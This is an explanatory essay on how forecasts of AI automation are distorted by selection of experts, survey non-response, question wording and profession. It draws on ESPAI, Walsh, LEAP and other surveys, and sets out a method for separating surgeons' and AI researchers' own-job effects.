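AI researchers and surgeons could also give different dates because their expectations about AI influenced which profession they chose, even if neither group knows more than the other or is protecting its own work. Someone who thinks machines will match human abilities within a few decades has more reason to go into AI research than someone who thinks it will take centuries.

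### How people end up in a field

A hundred equally well-informed computer scientists might make guesses for human-level AI that range evenly from 10 to 60 years away, with a median of 35. If the ten who expect it soonest decided to work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of things people can do, their median would be 12.5 years and the median of the other ninety would be 37.5. The gap would be 25 years, although neither group knows anything the other doesn't. Most of the distortion would be in the small group, whose median is 22.5 years earlier than that of the whole hundred, while the large group's is only 2.5 years later.

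AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* applies this reasoning to real forecasts and concludes that AI researchers' dates are probably too early, and those of AGI researchers even more so. The argument holds only to the extent that forecasts depend on personal judgement, as most AI forecasts do, because selection wouldn't distort a calculation that outsiders could check.

The evidence is a collection of public predictions compiled by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* gives the median prediction for each group of forecasters.

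| | Predictions since 2000 | Median year for human-level AI |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 13 | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 |
| Futurists | 6 | 2031 |
| Others | 6 | 2101 |

The AGI researchers' median forecast was 18 years earlier than that of the other AI researchers. The difference was about 5 years among the most optimistic in each group and at least 60 years among the least optimistic.

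These data are rough. In *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?*, Grace (2015) explains that a colleague sorted the forecasters using his knowledge of the field and some web searches, and that he probably knew some of their predictions already. The predictions also span at least 12 years, so some forecasters had seen more progress than others. Everyone in the collection had chosen to publish a date, and such people tend to expect AI sooner than people who are surveyed more randomly.

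Grace offers three explanations for the gap. AGI researchers may underestimate how long their own project will take, as people commonly do. Their closeness to the work may let them see something others haven't noticed yet. Or optimists may be more likely to enter the field, which she thinks must explain at least some of the gap. She considered whether the shapes of the groups' curves could distinguish between these explanations, but all three seemed to fit. AI Impacts also cautions that expertise is hard to rule out as a cause, and treats the size of the gap as the likely upper limit on the effect of selection.

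A study that followed students over time could better distinguish between the possible explanations. If those who later joined AGI projects had already forecast early dates as students, selection would be the more likely explanation. If their forecasts changed only after they joined, they would have learned something there or adopted their colleagues' views.

Selection could affect surgeons too. A medical student who expects robots to take over surgery may choose psychiatry, which would leave surgery with the people who expect it to last. AI researchers would then tend to forecast the automation of surgery too early, and surgeons too late, even if both groups were honest and equally well informed. This is a conjecture, and one piece of evidence suggests such effects may be small. A survey by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute found little difference between computer scientists and other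 academics, according to AI Impacts, which didn't examine the data in detail.

### Three conferences in one summer

Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, compared groups of AI specialists who answered the same questions in the summer of 2018. They approached randomly chosen attendees at ICML and IJCAI, two general AI conferences held one after the other in Stockholm, and at a Prague conference on human-level AI that included the annual meeting of AGI researchers. They collected 286 e-mail addresses in Stockholm, and 119 of these people completed the survey. In Prague they collected 120 addresses, and 45 people completed it.

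Respondents forecast when AI would be able to do 50%, 90% or 99% of the tasks that people are now paid to do, at least as well as a typical person. For 90% and 99%, they gave one date for a collection of specialized systems and another for a single broad system.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues give medians for the whole sample but don't tabulate them by conference. However, they regressed the logarithm of each person's 50% forecast on conference, job, region and gender. For a broad system that can do 99% of tasks, the coefficient for attending the Prague conference was −0.774, which means that Prague attendees' expected wait was about 0.46 (e^−0.774) times as long as that of otherwise similar people in Stockholm.

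| Tasks AI can do | Median wait, all respondents | Prague wait as a share of Stockholm wait | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, specialized systems | 10 years | 69% | 0.061 |
| 90%, specialized systems | 25 years | 51% | 0.002 |
| 90%, one broad system | 32.5 years | 50% | below 0.001 |
| 99%, specialized systems | 50 years | 54% | 0.002 |
| 99%, one broad system | 50 years | 46% | below 0.001 |

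Attendance was associated with earlier forecasts in all five scenarios, though the association for the nearest one was just short of statistical significance at the 5% level. In the other four, the Prague attendees expected to wait about half as long as non-attendees.

None of the job categories in the same regression (student, academic, researcher, engineer, executive and founder) had a significant effect on the forecast dates at the 5% level. Jobs may still matter, because the sample was small and the estimates were imprecise. For the nearest scenario, researchers' expected wait was about twice that of founders, with a p-value of 0.07. The whole regression explained only 6% to 16% of the variation in dates, so people at the same conference, in the same kind of job, still disagreed widely.

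Gruetzemacher and colleagues add that the Prague attendees were less uncertain, because fewer years separated their 10% and 90% dates. But that range was shorter by about the same factor as the forecast wait (0.47 against 0.46 for the broad system that does 99% of tasks), so the Prague attendees were about as uncertain relative to the length of their forecasts.

The survey has a cleaner comparison than the collection of public predictions, but it leaves the same three explanations open.

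### Who replies

A survey's results depend on who replies, even when the list of invitees is good. In 2023, about 15% of the researchers AI Impacts contacted took part in ESPAI. For the 2024 round, Portfolio reports 2,052 replies to 19,874 invitations, or 10%. AI Impacts cites an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median response rate of 26%, but expected only about 10% for surveys with more than 20,000 invitees. ESPAI's rate is therefore normal for its size, but its sample could still be biased.

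Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to answer the 2023 questions after reading them. He told Scientific American that many took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective" and that some asked respondents to assume somebody will eventually build HLMI, which not every AI researcher takes for granted (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*). Researchers who doubt it would presumably have given the latest dates, so if many of them declined for the same reason, ESPAI's forecast is too early.

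Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation to the survey because she rarely answers strangers who e-mail asking her to do extra work. She suspects that junior people are more likely to reply. Such a skew would probably matter less for the forecast dates, since ESPAI has found no reliable link between seniority and HLMI forecasts.

To limit non-response bias, AI Impacts wrote to each author individually, paid $50 for a completed survey, sent many reminders, and described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". About 15% of the people who looked at the questions left without answering any, and they could see no more than the first three pages. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end. Refusals by people who have read the questions, like Dietterich's, therefore can't account for most of the missing replies.

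AI Impacts also checked whether people worried about AI had inflated the survey's estimates of the risk of human extinction. Respondents who had barely thought about the social effects of very advanced AI gave the same median risk as everyone else, 5%. This check is weak evidence about dates, because a person can expect HLMI soon without worrying about it. Comparing respondents with non-respondents is more useful for that. In 2023, people who had studied in Asia were only 84% as likely to reply as the average invitee, and they expected HLMI earlier, so their lower response rate makes the forecast slightly too late.

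In 2024 AI Impacts let non-respondents explain why they had declined. Only twelve did, and two of them mentioned effects they expected this kind of research to have, such as helping campaigns to slow AI down. AI Impacts says an informal poll suggested that about 10% of non-respondents might have opinion-related reasons for declining, but it thinks the true share is probably lower.

If 10% of the people who didn't respond in 2023 would have answered "never", including them wouldn't delay the 50% date much. They would make up about 8.5% of invitees, so the average curve for everyone else would have to reach about 55% before the overall average reached 50%. In ESPAI's 2023 forecast, HLMI had a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. On a smooth curve through those two points, going from 50% to 55% takes about three years. If a third of all invitees would have answered "never",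 the date would move from 2047 to about 2071.

### Reweighting a sample

AI Impacts believes the 2024 round under-represents staff at the leading AI companies, and including more of them could move the date in the other direction. In the invented survey below, company researchers expect HLMI much sooner than university researchers do. The last three rows show the average forecast for different mixtures of the two groups.

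| Chance of HLMI within | 10 years | 15 years | 20 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company researchers | 55% | 70% | 80% | 86% |
| University researchers | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| Sample with 10% from companies | 24% | 34% | 44% | 54% |
| Sample with 30% from companies | 31% | 42% | 52% | 61% |
| Sample with 50% from companies | 38% | 50% | 60% | 68% |

If 10% of the sample works at companies, the average crosses 50% after about 23 years. If the true share in the field is 30%, analysts can correct the sample by giving each company researcher a weight of 3 (30% divided by 10%) and each university researcher a weight of about 0.78 (70% divided by 90%). The average then crosses 50% after 19 years. If half the sample worked at companies, it would cross after 15 years.

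Giving more weight to company researchers corrects the sample only if those who replied resemble those who didn't. ESPAI's invitation list also omits researchers whose employers no longer publish. If these researchers know about unpublished progress, giving more weight to company researchers who do publish won't make up for their absence.

The same arithmetic can create a gap between the forecasts of professions that agree. Among both surgeons and AI researchers, 30% could expect fast progress and 70% not, with the same beliefs as in the table. If people who expect fast progress made up 50% of respondents in the survey of AI researchers but only 10% in the survey of surgeons, the AI researchers' forecast would be eight years earlier.

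### Two formats for the same question

The wording of a question can change a forecast by more than that. In Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, respondents who were asked how likely HLMI was by certain years put a 50% chance of it 34 years away, while those who were asked when it would reach certain probabilities put it 17 years away. The first format alone would have given a date of 2057 and the second 2040, instead of the combined date of 2047.

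AI Impacts assigned the question formats at random, so differences between respondents can't plausibly explain such a large gap between formats. The gap is about as large as the 18-year difference between AGI researchers and other AI researchers in the public predictions.

One possible reason is that each format suggests something about the answer. Respondents asked for the year when HLMI becomes 90% likely may assume it will come and choose a date within a lifetime or so. Those asked for its probability within 10, 20 and 50 years can express doubt by entering low numbers. If they give only 30% for 50 years, the fitted curve reaches 50% much later, at a date they never wrote down.

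Gruetzemacher and colleagues used fixed probabilities for all five of their scenarios, so part of any difference between their dates and ESPAI's combined date may come from the question format, as well as from the different definitions and samples.

The effect of wording varies. The 2023 ESPAI survey included three slightly different questions about human extinction, and the median answer to each was 5% or 10%. AI Impacts describes a 2023 experiment by Karger and colleagues in which people first read examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and then gave probabilities in the form "1 in X". Their estimates of extinction risk were almost a million times lower than those given with the usual wording. AI Impacts knows of no other study that has found an effect this large.

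### Every task or every occupation

The largest effect of wording on forecast dates in ESPAI may be the gap between the question about all tasks (HLMI) and the one about all occupations (FAOL).

| ESPAI round | 50% date for HLMI | 50% date for FAOL | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, or be close to it. AI Impacts again assigned the questions at random. The gap in years between the forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which concerns tasks, and full automation of labor (FAOL), which concerns occupations, has shrunk since 2022. The ratio has risen, however, with respondents putting FAOL 3.7 times as far away as HLMI in 2022 and 4.1 times as far in 2024.

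Grace and colleagues say they don't know the cause, but they mention several differences between the questions. Only the HLMI question includes the assumption that science continues without major disruption, so respondents forecasting FAOL may have allowed for wars or other disasters. This can't be the main cause, because the gap begins too early. The 2023 respondents gave FAOL a 10% chance by 2037, but the smooth curve for HLMI reaches about 33% by then. Disruption alone would explain the difference only if respondents saw about a 70% chance that a disaster would stop AI progress by 2037.

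"Task" may also make respondents think of short, well-defined desk work, while "occupation" may make them think of physical work, responsibility for others, and problems that nobody has defined yet. Respondents who confuse feasibility with adoption would also forecast a later date for FAOL.

The questions before FAOL may also create some of the differences, since respondents have just estimated when the four listed occupations will be automated, along with one they chose as likely to be among the last. Someone might say 10 years for truck drivers, 35 for surgeons and 50 for AI researchers, then choose novelists and say 70. To be consistent, they would have to answer at least 70 years for all occupations, even if they would have said 30 without the earlier questions. Respondents may also feel that each harder job should be automated noticeably later than the one before.

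That wouldn't necessarily make the later date less accurate. The earlier questions prompt respondents to think of hard cases, much as the surgeon's list of difficulties corrected the outsider's five steps. People who date HLMI without first considering individual occupations may forget the hardest ones. AI Impacts could measure the effect by leaving out the occupation questions for a random half of the FAOL group, but this wouldn't show which answer was more accurate.

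The exact FAOL dates also deserve less confidence than the HLMI dates. Respondents given the fixed-years format were usually asked about at most 50 years ahead, while 2116 was 93 years away. Their date therefore often depends on the shape of the fitted curve far beyond the last point they were asked about. Adamczewski combined the answers to both questions into a single forecast and got 2073, which is 26 years later than the HLMI group's forecast and 43 years earlier than the FAOL group's.

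### Forecasting what a panel will conclude

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) led to a different dispute about wording. The institute, a nonprofit, surveys computer scientists, economists and other experts every month, along with members of the public (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). One question described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030 and asked panellists to estimate what share of the panel would later say that each scenario best matched what had happened.

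The average expert's answer for the rapid scenario was 23%, which the institute first reported as a 23% chance of that scenario. A forum user called titotal objected that the experts' answer and the chance of the scenario are different quantities. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the institute's forum post about the panel, the institute then corrected both its report and the post. Both now state that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario.

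Two people with different beliefs can both answer 23%. One thinks there is a 23% chance of progress so rapid that the whole panel will choose the rapid scenario, and that otherwise nobody will. The other is sure that progress will be moderate, but expects 23% of the panel to see it as rapid. Panellists also choose the *closest* of three scenarios, so they could pick the rapid one even if several of the advances it describes hadn't happened.

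The question relies on a panel vote because no instrument measures whether progress was "rapid", and a vote gives the institute a definite result against which to score the forecasts. The answers are close to ordinary probabilities if the panel ends up nearly unanimous, but if a split is likely, they mostly reflect how panellists expect each other to vote.

This format would make comparisons between professions especially hard to interpret. If AI researchers predicted how a panel of AI researchers would judge robotic surgery, and surgeons predicted how a panel of surgeons would judge it, the two groups would be forecasting different votes. Their answers could differ even if they agreed about what the robots will be able to do.

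### Comparing dates from separate surveys

Forecast dates from separate surveys of two professions can't be compared unless the question wording matches. If one survey asked AI researchers for the year when machines have a 50% chance of outperforming surgeons, and another asked surgeons for the probability within 20 years, the difference in format alone could produce a gap. In 2023, this difference produced a 17-year gap in forecasts of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Even identically worded questions aren't comparable if only one survey asks them after a series of questions about other jobs.

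The gap between ESPAI's forecast dates for surgery and AI research is less vulnerable to these problems, because the same people gave both dates, in the same format and the same block of questions. A sample with too many optimists would make both dates too early, and the fixed-years format would probably make both later. To create the 51-year gap found in 2016, selection or wording would have to affect the date for AI research far more than the date for surgery.

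## What a fair comparison between professions requires

To find out how much of the gap between the automation forecasts for surgery and AI research comes from the respondents' own profession, researchers would have to ask both surgeons and AI researchers about both jobs. ESPAI surveys only AI researchers, so it provides their forecasts for both jobs but none from surgeons.

Asking surgeons only about surgery wouldn't complete the comparison. If they gave a later date for its automation than AI researchers did, they might be protecting their profession, or they might expect AI to progress slowly everywhere. Marino Fages (2024), in *Motivated Forecasts*, faced the same problem in Argentina before the 2023 presidential election. Supporters of Sergio Massa, the economy minister, gave lower estimates of current unemployment than other voters did. Marino Fages points out that this doesn't establish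 a bias towards Massa, because they might have given lower estimates whoever was in charge. Every participant in the experiment therefore forecast the economy under each candidate.

### Two professions and two jobs

A simple formula separates the things that can make a forecast late:

Y(r, j) = m + a(r) + b(j) + d(r) when r = j

Y(r, j) = m + a(r) + b(j) otherwise

Y is the average number of years until automation that people in profession r forecast for job j, and m is a common baseline. The group's general optimism is a(r), which is negative if the group expects everything to happen sooner, and the job's difficulty is b(j). The own-job effect, d(r), applies only when respondents forecast their own job.

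Psychologists use a similar formula, the Social Relations Model, for the impressions people form of each other. In Kenny's example of a sorority, Kim's rating of Khloé is the sum of the group's average rating, Kim's tendency to rate everyone high or low, everyone's tendency to rate Khloé high or low, and whatever is unique to Kim's view of Khloé. The own-job effect is a special case of that last part.

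In an invented survey, the two professions give these average forecasts, in years from now:

| Respondents | AI research | Surgery | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Surgeons | 15 | 35 | −20 |

Subtracting one job's date from the other within a row removes m and a(r), since they affect both dates equally. That leaves:

AI researchers: 30 − 20 = b(AI research) − b(surgery) + d(AI researchers)

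Surgeons: 15 − 35 = b(AI research) − b(surgery) − d(surgeons)

Subtracting the second line from the first also removes the difficulty of the jobs:

(30 − 20) − (15 − 35) = d(AI researchers) + d(surgeons) = 30

Half of 30 is 15, so on average each profession gives its own job 15 extra years.

The AI researchers' row alone isn't enough to calculate this number. As with ESPAI's 51-year gap, the 10-year difference in that row could come entirely from the jobs or entirely from the respondents. The own-job effect could even be 15 years, if surgery would take 5 years longer to automate than AI research.

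Even all four averages give only the sum of the two own-job effects. The 30 years could be 15 from each profession, or 30 from one and none from the other. Forecasts from a group that holds neither job, such as accountants, can separate the two effects. If accountants forecast 22 years for AI research and 24 for surgery, their answers would put surgery 2 years later, which would make the own-job effect 12 years for AI researchers and 18 for surgeons. However, accountants know little about either job, so their 2-year difference could easily be wrong. Adding a third profession and its job to the survey would help more. Three professions forecasting three jobs produce nine averages, one more than the formula needs to estimate each own-job effect, so they can also be used to check whether the formula fits.

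### How many people it takes

Suppose 800 people take part, with 200 in each of the four cells, and each person forecasts one job. If the answers within a cell have a standard deviation of 20 years, the standard error of each average is 20/√200, or about 1.4 years. The four averages are independent, so their variances add:

standard error of the sum of the two effects = √(4 × 20²/200) = √8 ≈ 2.8 years

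The average own-job effect is half the sum, so its standard error is about 1.4 years. The 95% interval around 15 years runs from about 12 to 18 years. A survey of this size would detect a true effect of 4 years about 80% of the time, but would usually miss an effect of 1 year. If the standard deviation were 40 years, the standard error would double.

A survey needs fewer respondents if each person forecasts both jobs. If the two forecasts have a correlation of 0.5 across respondents, 400 people give a standard error of 1 year. The first answer may influence the second, so half of the respondents in each profession should forecast surgery first and the other half AI research first.

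### Why the own-job effect is ambiguous

An own-job effect of 15 years isn't necessarily a bias. Self-protection and task knowledge both affect respondents' forecasts for their own job in particular, so d includes both. Technology knowledge mostly affects a(r), because a better idea of how fast AI is improving changes a group's dates for both jobs.

Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, found that peer reviewers at the US National Institutes of Health were both better informed and more biased about projects in their own area. Their expertise improved decisions at least as much as their bias harmed them, so replacing them with impartial outsiders might have made the decisions worse. Li told the American Economic Association that getting experts' information without their conflicts of interest is "a much harder problem." Social psychologists have found the same combination in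 how people see their own groups. According to Judd (1995), in *Stereotypes and Ethnocentrism*, people view their own group more favorably than other groups, but also seem to perceive its attributes more accurately.

Members of a profession may even expect earlier automation than outsiders do, because they know how much of their work is routine. Similarly, Krisch reports in *Tough Crowd* on a study in which expert reviewers were more likely to write harsh critiques of papers close to their own work. The review *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) mentions that workers may overestimate or underestimate automation, either because they fear losing their jobs or because they don't know what AI can do. Fear alone could cause either error, since some frightened people deny a threat and others dwell on it.

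An own-job effect of zero is therefore ambiguous too. Surgeons could add 10 years to their forecast out of pride and subtract 10 because they know that most operations are routine.

### Separating protection from knowledge

Paying people for accurate forecasts discourages them from saying what they would like to be true. In Marino Fages's experiment, 1,162 students and alumni of an Argentine university forecast inflation, unemployment and exchange rates. Half could earn extra chances at a $100 prize for accurate economic forecasts, and the other half for accurate forecasts on unrelated subjects, such as football. Paying for economic accuracy narrowed the gap between people's forecasts for different candidates, which suggests that part of the gap came from their political preferences.

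In *Wishful Thinking* (Mayraz, 2011), 145 Oxford students predicted the price of wheat from charts of past prices. Mayraz randomly assigned them to be "farmers", who earned more if the price turned out high, or "bakers", who earned more if it turned out low. Farmers predicted higher prices than bakers, and superior knowledge can't explain the gap because the roles were random. Raising the maximum bonus for accuracy from £1 to £5 didn't shrink the gap. It was larger for charts that the students found harder to predict.

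Engelmann, LeBreton and colleagues offer a possible explanation for such mixed results in *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking*. In their four experiments, higher pay for accuracy reduced wishful thinking only when participants could become more accurate by trying harder. Trying harder may not make a forecast about surgery decades from now much more accurate. If pay shrank the own-job effect, self-protection probably caused some of it, but a lack of change wouldn't rule self-protection out. Researchers also can't pay for accuracy until the event happens or the deadline passes, so such payments suit questions about the next year or two.

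A second approach is to give information to a randomly chosen part of each profession. Suppose AI researchers who read a surgeon's account of an operation moved their date for surgery from 20 years to 30. The average own-job effect would fall from 15 years to 10, and that 5-year fall would be due to task knowledge the researchers had lacked. If surgeons who read about AI research then moved their date for it from 15 years to 25, the effect would fall to 5. The remaining 5 years could come from protection, or from knowledge that nobody put into words. Giving surgeons facts about AI would test a different possibility, that they give surgery a late date because they haven't seen what surgical robots can already do.

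Brüll, Mäurer and Rostam-Afschar (2025), in *Beliefs about Bots*, tried something like this with 1,736 respondents in Germany, 98% of them tax advisors. They asked what share of the core activities in four tax jobs a machine could already do. They then showed random groups a government research institute's estimates for either two or all four of the jobs, and asked again. The last column below is for the group that saw all four estimates.

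| Job | Institute's estimate | Respondents who began below it | Average rise after seeing all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax clerk | 100% | 99.3% | 13.1 points |
| Certified tax assistant | 80% | 93.9% | 12.2 points |
| Tax advisor | 62% | 97.7% | 9.1 points |
| Auditor | 57% | 89.1% | 9.3 points |

Brüll and colleagues conclude that respondents' beliefs about their own job, tax advisor, hardly responded to the information. They base this on a "learning rate", which measures whether the information made people rely less on their original estimate and was indistinguishable from zero for tax advisors. But the average estimate for tax advisors rose by 9.1 points, almost as much as for auditors, so respondents don't seem to have been especially stubborn about their own job. Their original estimates were also below the institute's for all four jobs, which looks more like general doubt about automation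 than an own-job effect. Calculating the own-job effect would require a survey of auditors or tax clerks.

The institute's estimates are expert judgements, so respondents in the experiment who moved towards them did not necessarily become more accurate. Some may have repeated a number they had just seen. This limitation would apply to any survey of this kind.

Questions about single tasks can help because they leave less room for different ideas of what a job includes. If surgeons and AI researchers agreed on when a machine could clip an artery, close a wound and control sudden bleeding, but disagreed on when it could do a surgeon's whole job, the likely cause would be that surgeons were considering tasks the researchers hadn't thought of. If surgeons gave later dates for every task, and the gap was largest for the prestigious ones, it would be more plausible that they were protecting their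 profession.

Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), in *Future of Work with AI Agents*, collected ratings of 844 computer-based tasks from 1,500 US workers and 52 AI experts. The workers rated only tasks from their own occupation that they said they knew, so their ratings can't be compared with how they would rate other people's work. Workers also rated how much they wanted AI to do each task, while experts rated how far current AI could do it, so a difference between the two groups' ratings doesn't necessarily mean they disagree.

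Comparing forecasts with outcomes is the most direct test, but it is slow. If machines came to outperform surgeons 33 years from now, the surgeons' forecast of 35 years would have a signed error of +2 years, and the AI researchers' forecast of 20 years an error of −13 years. That would suggest the surgeons' longer forecast reflected knowledge rather than bias. The test needs forecasts for many tasks, including some that are expected to be automated soon.

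### Differences that do not cancel out

Comparing both professions' forecasts for both jobs removes anything that shifts a group's two forecasts by the same number of years. Other differences between the groups remain, and some can look like an effect of forecasting one's own job.

Every profession needs the same question wording and format, or a random choice between the same formats, because format can change the forecasts. In 2023, one of ESPAI's two formats produced a forecast wait for HLMI twice as long as the other. If only the surgeons received a format that doubled every wait, their answers of 15 and 35 years would become 30 and 70, and the average own-job effect would rise from 15 years to 25 even though nobody's beliefs had changed.

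The question also has to define success. "Outperform a surgeon" could mean doing routine operations as well as an average surgeon or the hardest ones as well as the best, and surgeons may have the higher standard in mind for their own field. The question should therefore name the operations, the acceptable rate of complications and the cost. Even AI specialists find such ratings difficult. OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 2* describes a 2022 study in which 12 experts rated AI on 13 occupational assignments, partly to learn what made the ratings hard. The project varied the length and detail of the descriptions to see how this affected the results.

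Respondents should give separate dates for when a machine could do the work, when the law would allow it and when it would be in common use. SHRM's *Automation, Generative AI, and Job Displacement Risk in U.S. Employment*, a brief from an association of human resources professionals, estimates that 63.3% of US jobs have at least one nontechnical barrier to displacement by automation. In the invented survey, surgeons might believe that machines could perform surgery in 20 years but that hospitals would not use them for 35, and mistakenly answer 35. If they answered 20, the average own-job effect would fall from 15 years to 7.5.

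Matching the groups by country matters because nationality can affect the gap between forecasts for the two jobs as well as general optimism. In the 2016 ESPAI, respondents educated in Europe forecast that AI research would be automated 34 years after surgery, while those educated in North America forecast a gap of 83 years. Both figures come from small samples, but replacing one group with the other would change the estimated own-job effect by about 25 years. The groups also need to be matched by seniority. The 2023 respondents had worked in their area of AI for a median of 5 years, so a sample of senior surgeons would differ from them in experience as well as profession.

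Analysts also need a rule for people who answer "never". Grace and colleagues replaced such answers with 100 million years, which is harmless when averaging probability curves, but one such answer among 200 would add 500,000 years to a simple average of years. Dropping these respondents would hide part of the own-job effect if, for example, surgeons said "never" mostly about surgery. If fewer than half of respondents say "never", analysts can avoid both problems by using the median and ranking those answers later than all others.

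Medians also limit the influence of a few very late dates. The alternative is to analyze the logarithm of the years, which compares forecasts by their ratios instead of their differences. In the invented survey, (30/20) / (15/35) = 3.5, and the square root of 3.5 is about 1.9, so on average each profession multiplies the forecast wait for its own job by about 1.9.

Comparing forecasts in years or in logarithms can lead to different conclusions. Suppose AI researchers forecast 20 years for AI research and 10 for surgery, while surgeons forecast 40 and 20. In years, each profession appears to shorten the forecast for its own job by 5 years. On a log scale, which compares ratios, there is no own-job effect, because surgeons' forecasts are twice as long for both jobs. When each profession expects its own job to be automated last, as in the first example, the effect is positive on either scale.

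### A checklist for judging a study

- Did both professions forecast both jobs? If not, the study can't measure an own-job effect.
- Did a group with neither job, or a third profession, take part? Otherwise only the average of the two own-job effects is available.
- Did everyone receive the same wording and format, with the order of the jobs randomized?
- Does the question define what the machine must do, how well and at what cost?
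- Are there separate dates for feasibility, legal permission and adoption?
- Are the professions similar in country and seniority, and did similar shares of each reply?
- Is the own-job effect at least twice its standard error?
- How did the analysts treat "never", and does the result hold for both medians and log years?
- Did the researchers vary pay or information at random, or ask about single tasks, to separate protection from knowledge?
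- Have enough of the forecast events come due to show which profession was closer?

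## What different groups say when asked the same question

In several surveys, AI specialists and other groups answered the same questions. None of the surveys had surgeons as a separate group, but together they allow comparisons between kinds of experts, between experts and the public, and among AI researchers.

### Seventy jobs and three groups

The computer scientist Toby Walsh (2017) made an early comparison of this kind in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*. He took the 70 occupations that Frey and Osborne's researchers had labelled and asked three new groups which were at risk of automation in the next two decades: 200 authors from two AI conferences, 101 robotics specialists, and 548 readers of The Conversation, a website where academics write about the news. Each occupation came with a link to a description of the work and its skills, so respondents had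 more information than the single word "Surgeon" used in ESPAI.

Walsh also asked when HLMI would arrive, but he defined it less strictly than ESPAI did. His definition was a computer that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human, whatever it costs.

| | Jobs at risk, out of 70 (mean) | 10% chance of HLMI | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robotics experts | 29.0 | 2033 | 2065 | 2118 |
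| AI experts | 31.1 | 2035 | 2061 | 2109 |
| Non-experts | 36.5 | 2026 | 2039 | 2060 |

The two expert groups barely differed. Their job counts were two apart, which is not statistically significant (p = 0.096), and their 50% dates were four years apart, which is small compared with the gaps between answer options, such as the one from 2050 to 2075. Non-experts named about five more jobs than the AI experts and expected HLMI in half the time (22 years instead of 44).

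The groups' answers still overlapped a great deal. The number of jobs people named had a standard deviation of about 11 in each group. If the answers follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen non-expert would name more jobs than a randomly chosen AI expert only about 64% of the time. People who expected HLMI later also tended to name fewer jobs, so both answers may reflect a general expectation about how fast AI will improve.

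"Physicians and Surgeons" was one of the 70 occupations, but Walsh reports only how many jobs each group called at risk in total. Across the list, non-experts were on average about 8 percentage points more likely than AI experts to call a job at risk. The difference could be the same for every job, or large for some and absent for surgery and other medical work. Counts for each occupation would show which is true, because samples of this size are large enough to detect a gap of about 10 points on a single job.

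The groups also reached the survey in different ways. The readers followed a link from an article about an AI program that had just beaten some of the world's top poker players. The article also introduced Frey and Osborne's report. The readers' median was 37 jobs at risk, the same number that Frey and Osborne's labellers had chosen. This may be a coincidence, but people who have just read about an AI victory might well name more jobs than they otherwise would.

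Some samples of AI specialists also give early dates. Walsh took his definition of HLMI from Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom's 2012–2013 survey, in which 170 people working in AI gave a median 50% date of 2040. The largest group in that survey, 72 people, came from a conference on AGI. The 2040 date is one year later than that of Walsh's non-experts and 21 years earlier than that of his AI experts. Choosing different specialists therefore changed the date about as much as replacing specialists with non-experts did.

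ESPAI's 2016 respondents were much closer to Walsh's experts. Grace and colleagues report a median of 2057 and take the similarity as a sign that machine learning researchers' views on HLMI are not unusual among AI experts. The match is slightly less close than it looks because ESPAI used a stricter definition, which required machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people. All else being equal, that should have produced a later date than Walsh's, but the date was four years earlier.

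### Four kinds of expert on one panel

LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's monthly panel, compares a wider range of professions. At its launch in 2025, its experts included 76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public also take part.

In April and May 2026 the panel forecast the arrival of AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines it as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must do so on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. The occupations covered include AI research but not surgery.

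Panellists estimated the probability that more than half of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The median was 80% for both experts and superforecasters. They then forecast the year this would happen, assuming it does. The experts' median was 2050 and the superforecasters' was 2047.

The experts put a 25% chance on AGI by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, if it comes at all. These dates leave out the 20% chance that the panel never agrees before 2100, so they are earlier than ESPAI-style dates would be. Multiplying each probability by 0.8 gives 20%, 40% and 60%, which puts even odds in the late 2050s. This conversion is rough because it combines medians from two questions, but it shows why 2050 can't be compared directly with the 2042 that ESPAI's respondents gave for HLMI.

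Using the panel's first three rounds, in 2025, the institute compared all six pairs of the four expert professions on 68 forecasts about the speed of AI progress. Of the 408 comparisons, 32 (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference at the 5% level, while chance alone would produce about 20. If the comparisons were independent, 32 would be surprisingly high, but the same people answered many of the questions, so a few unusually pessimistic economists could affect dozens of comparisons. The institute concluded that the four professions largely predict similar futures.

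This is good evidence against a large gap between groups such as economists and computer scientists, but small gaps could remain. With about 70 people in each group, comparing answers to a single question would usually miss a gap smaller than about half the standard deviation of the answers. Only 20 of the 76 industry experts worked at one of five leading AI companies, so the industry group's average is weak evidence of what staff there think. Anthropic's survey found its own staff far more confident than US workers, but each group was judging its own work.

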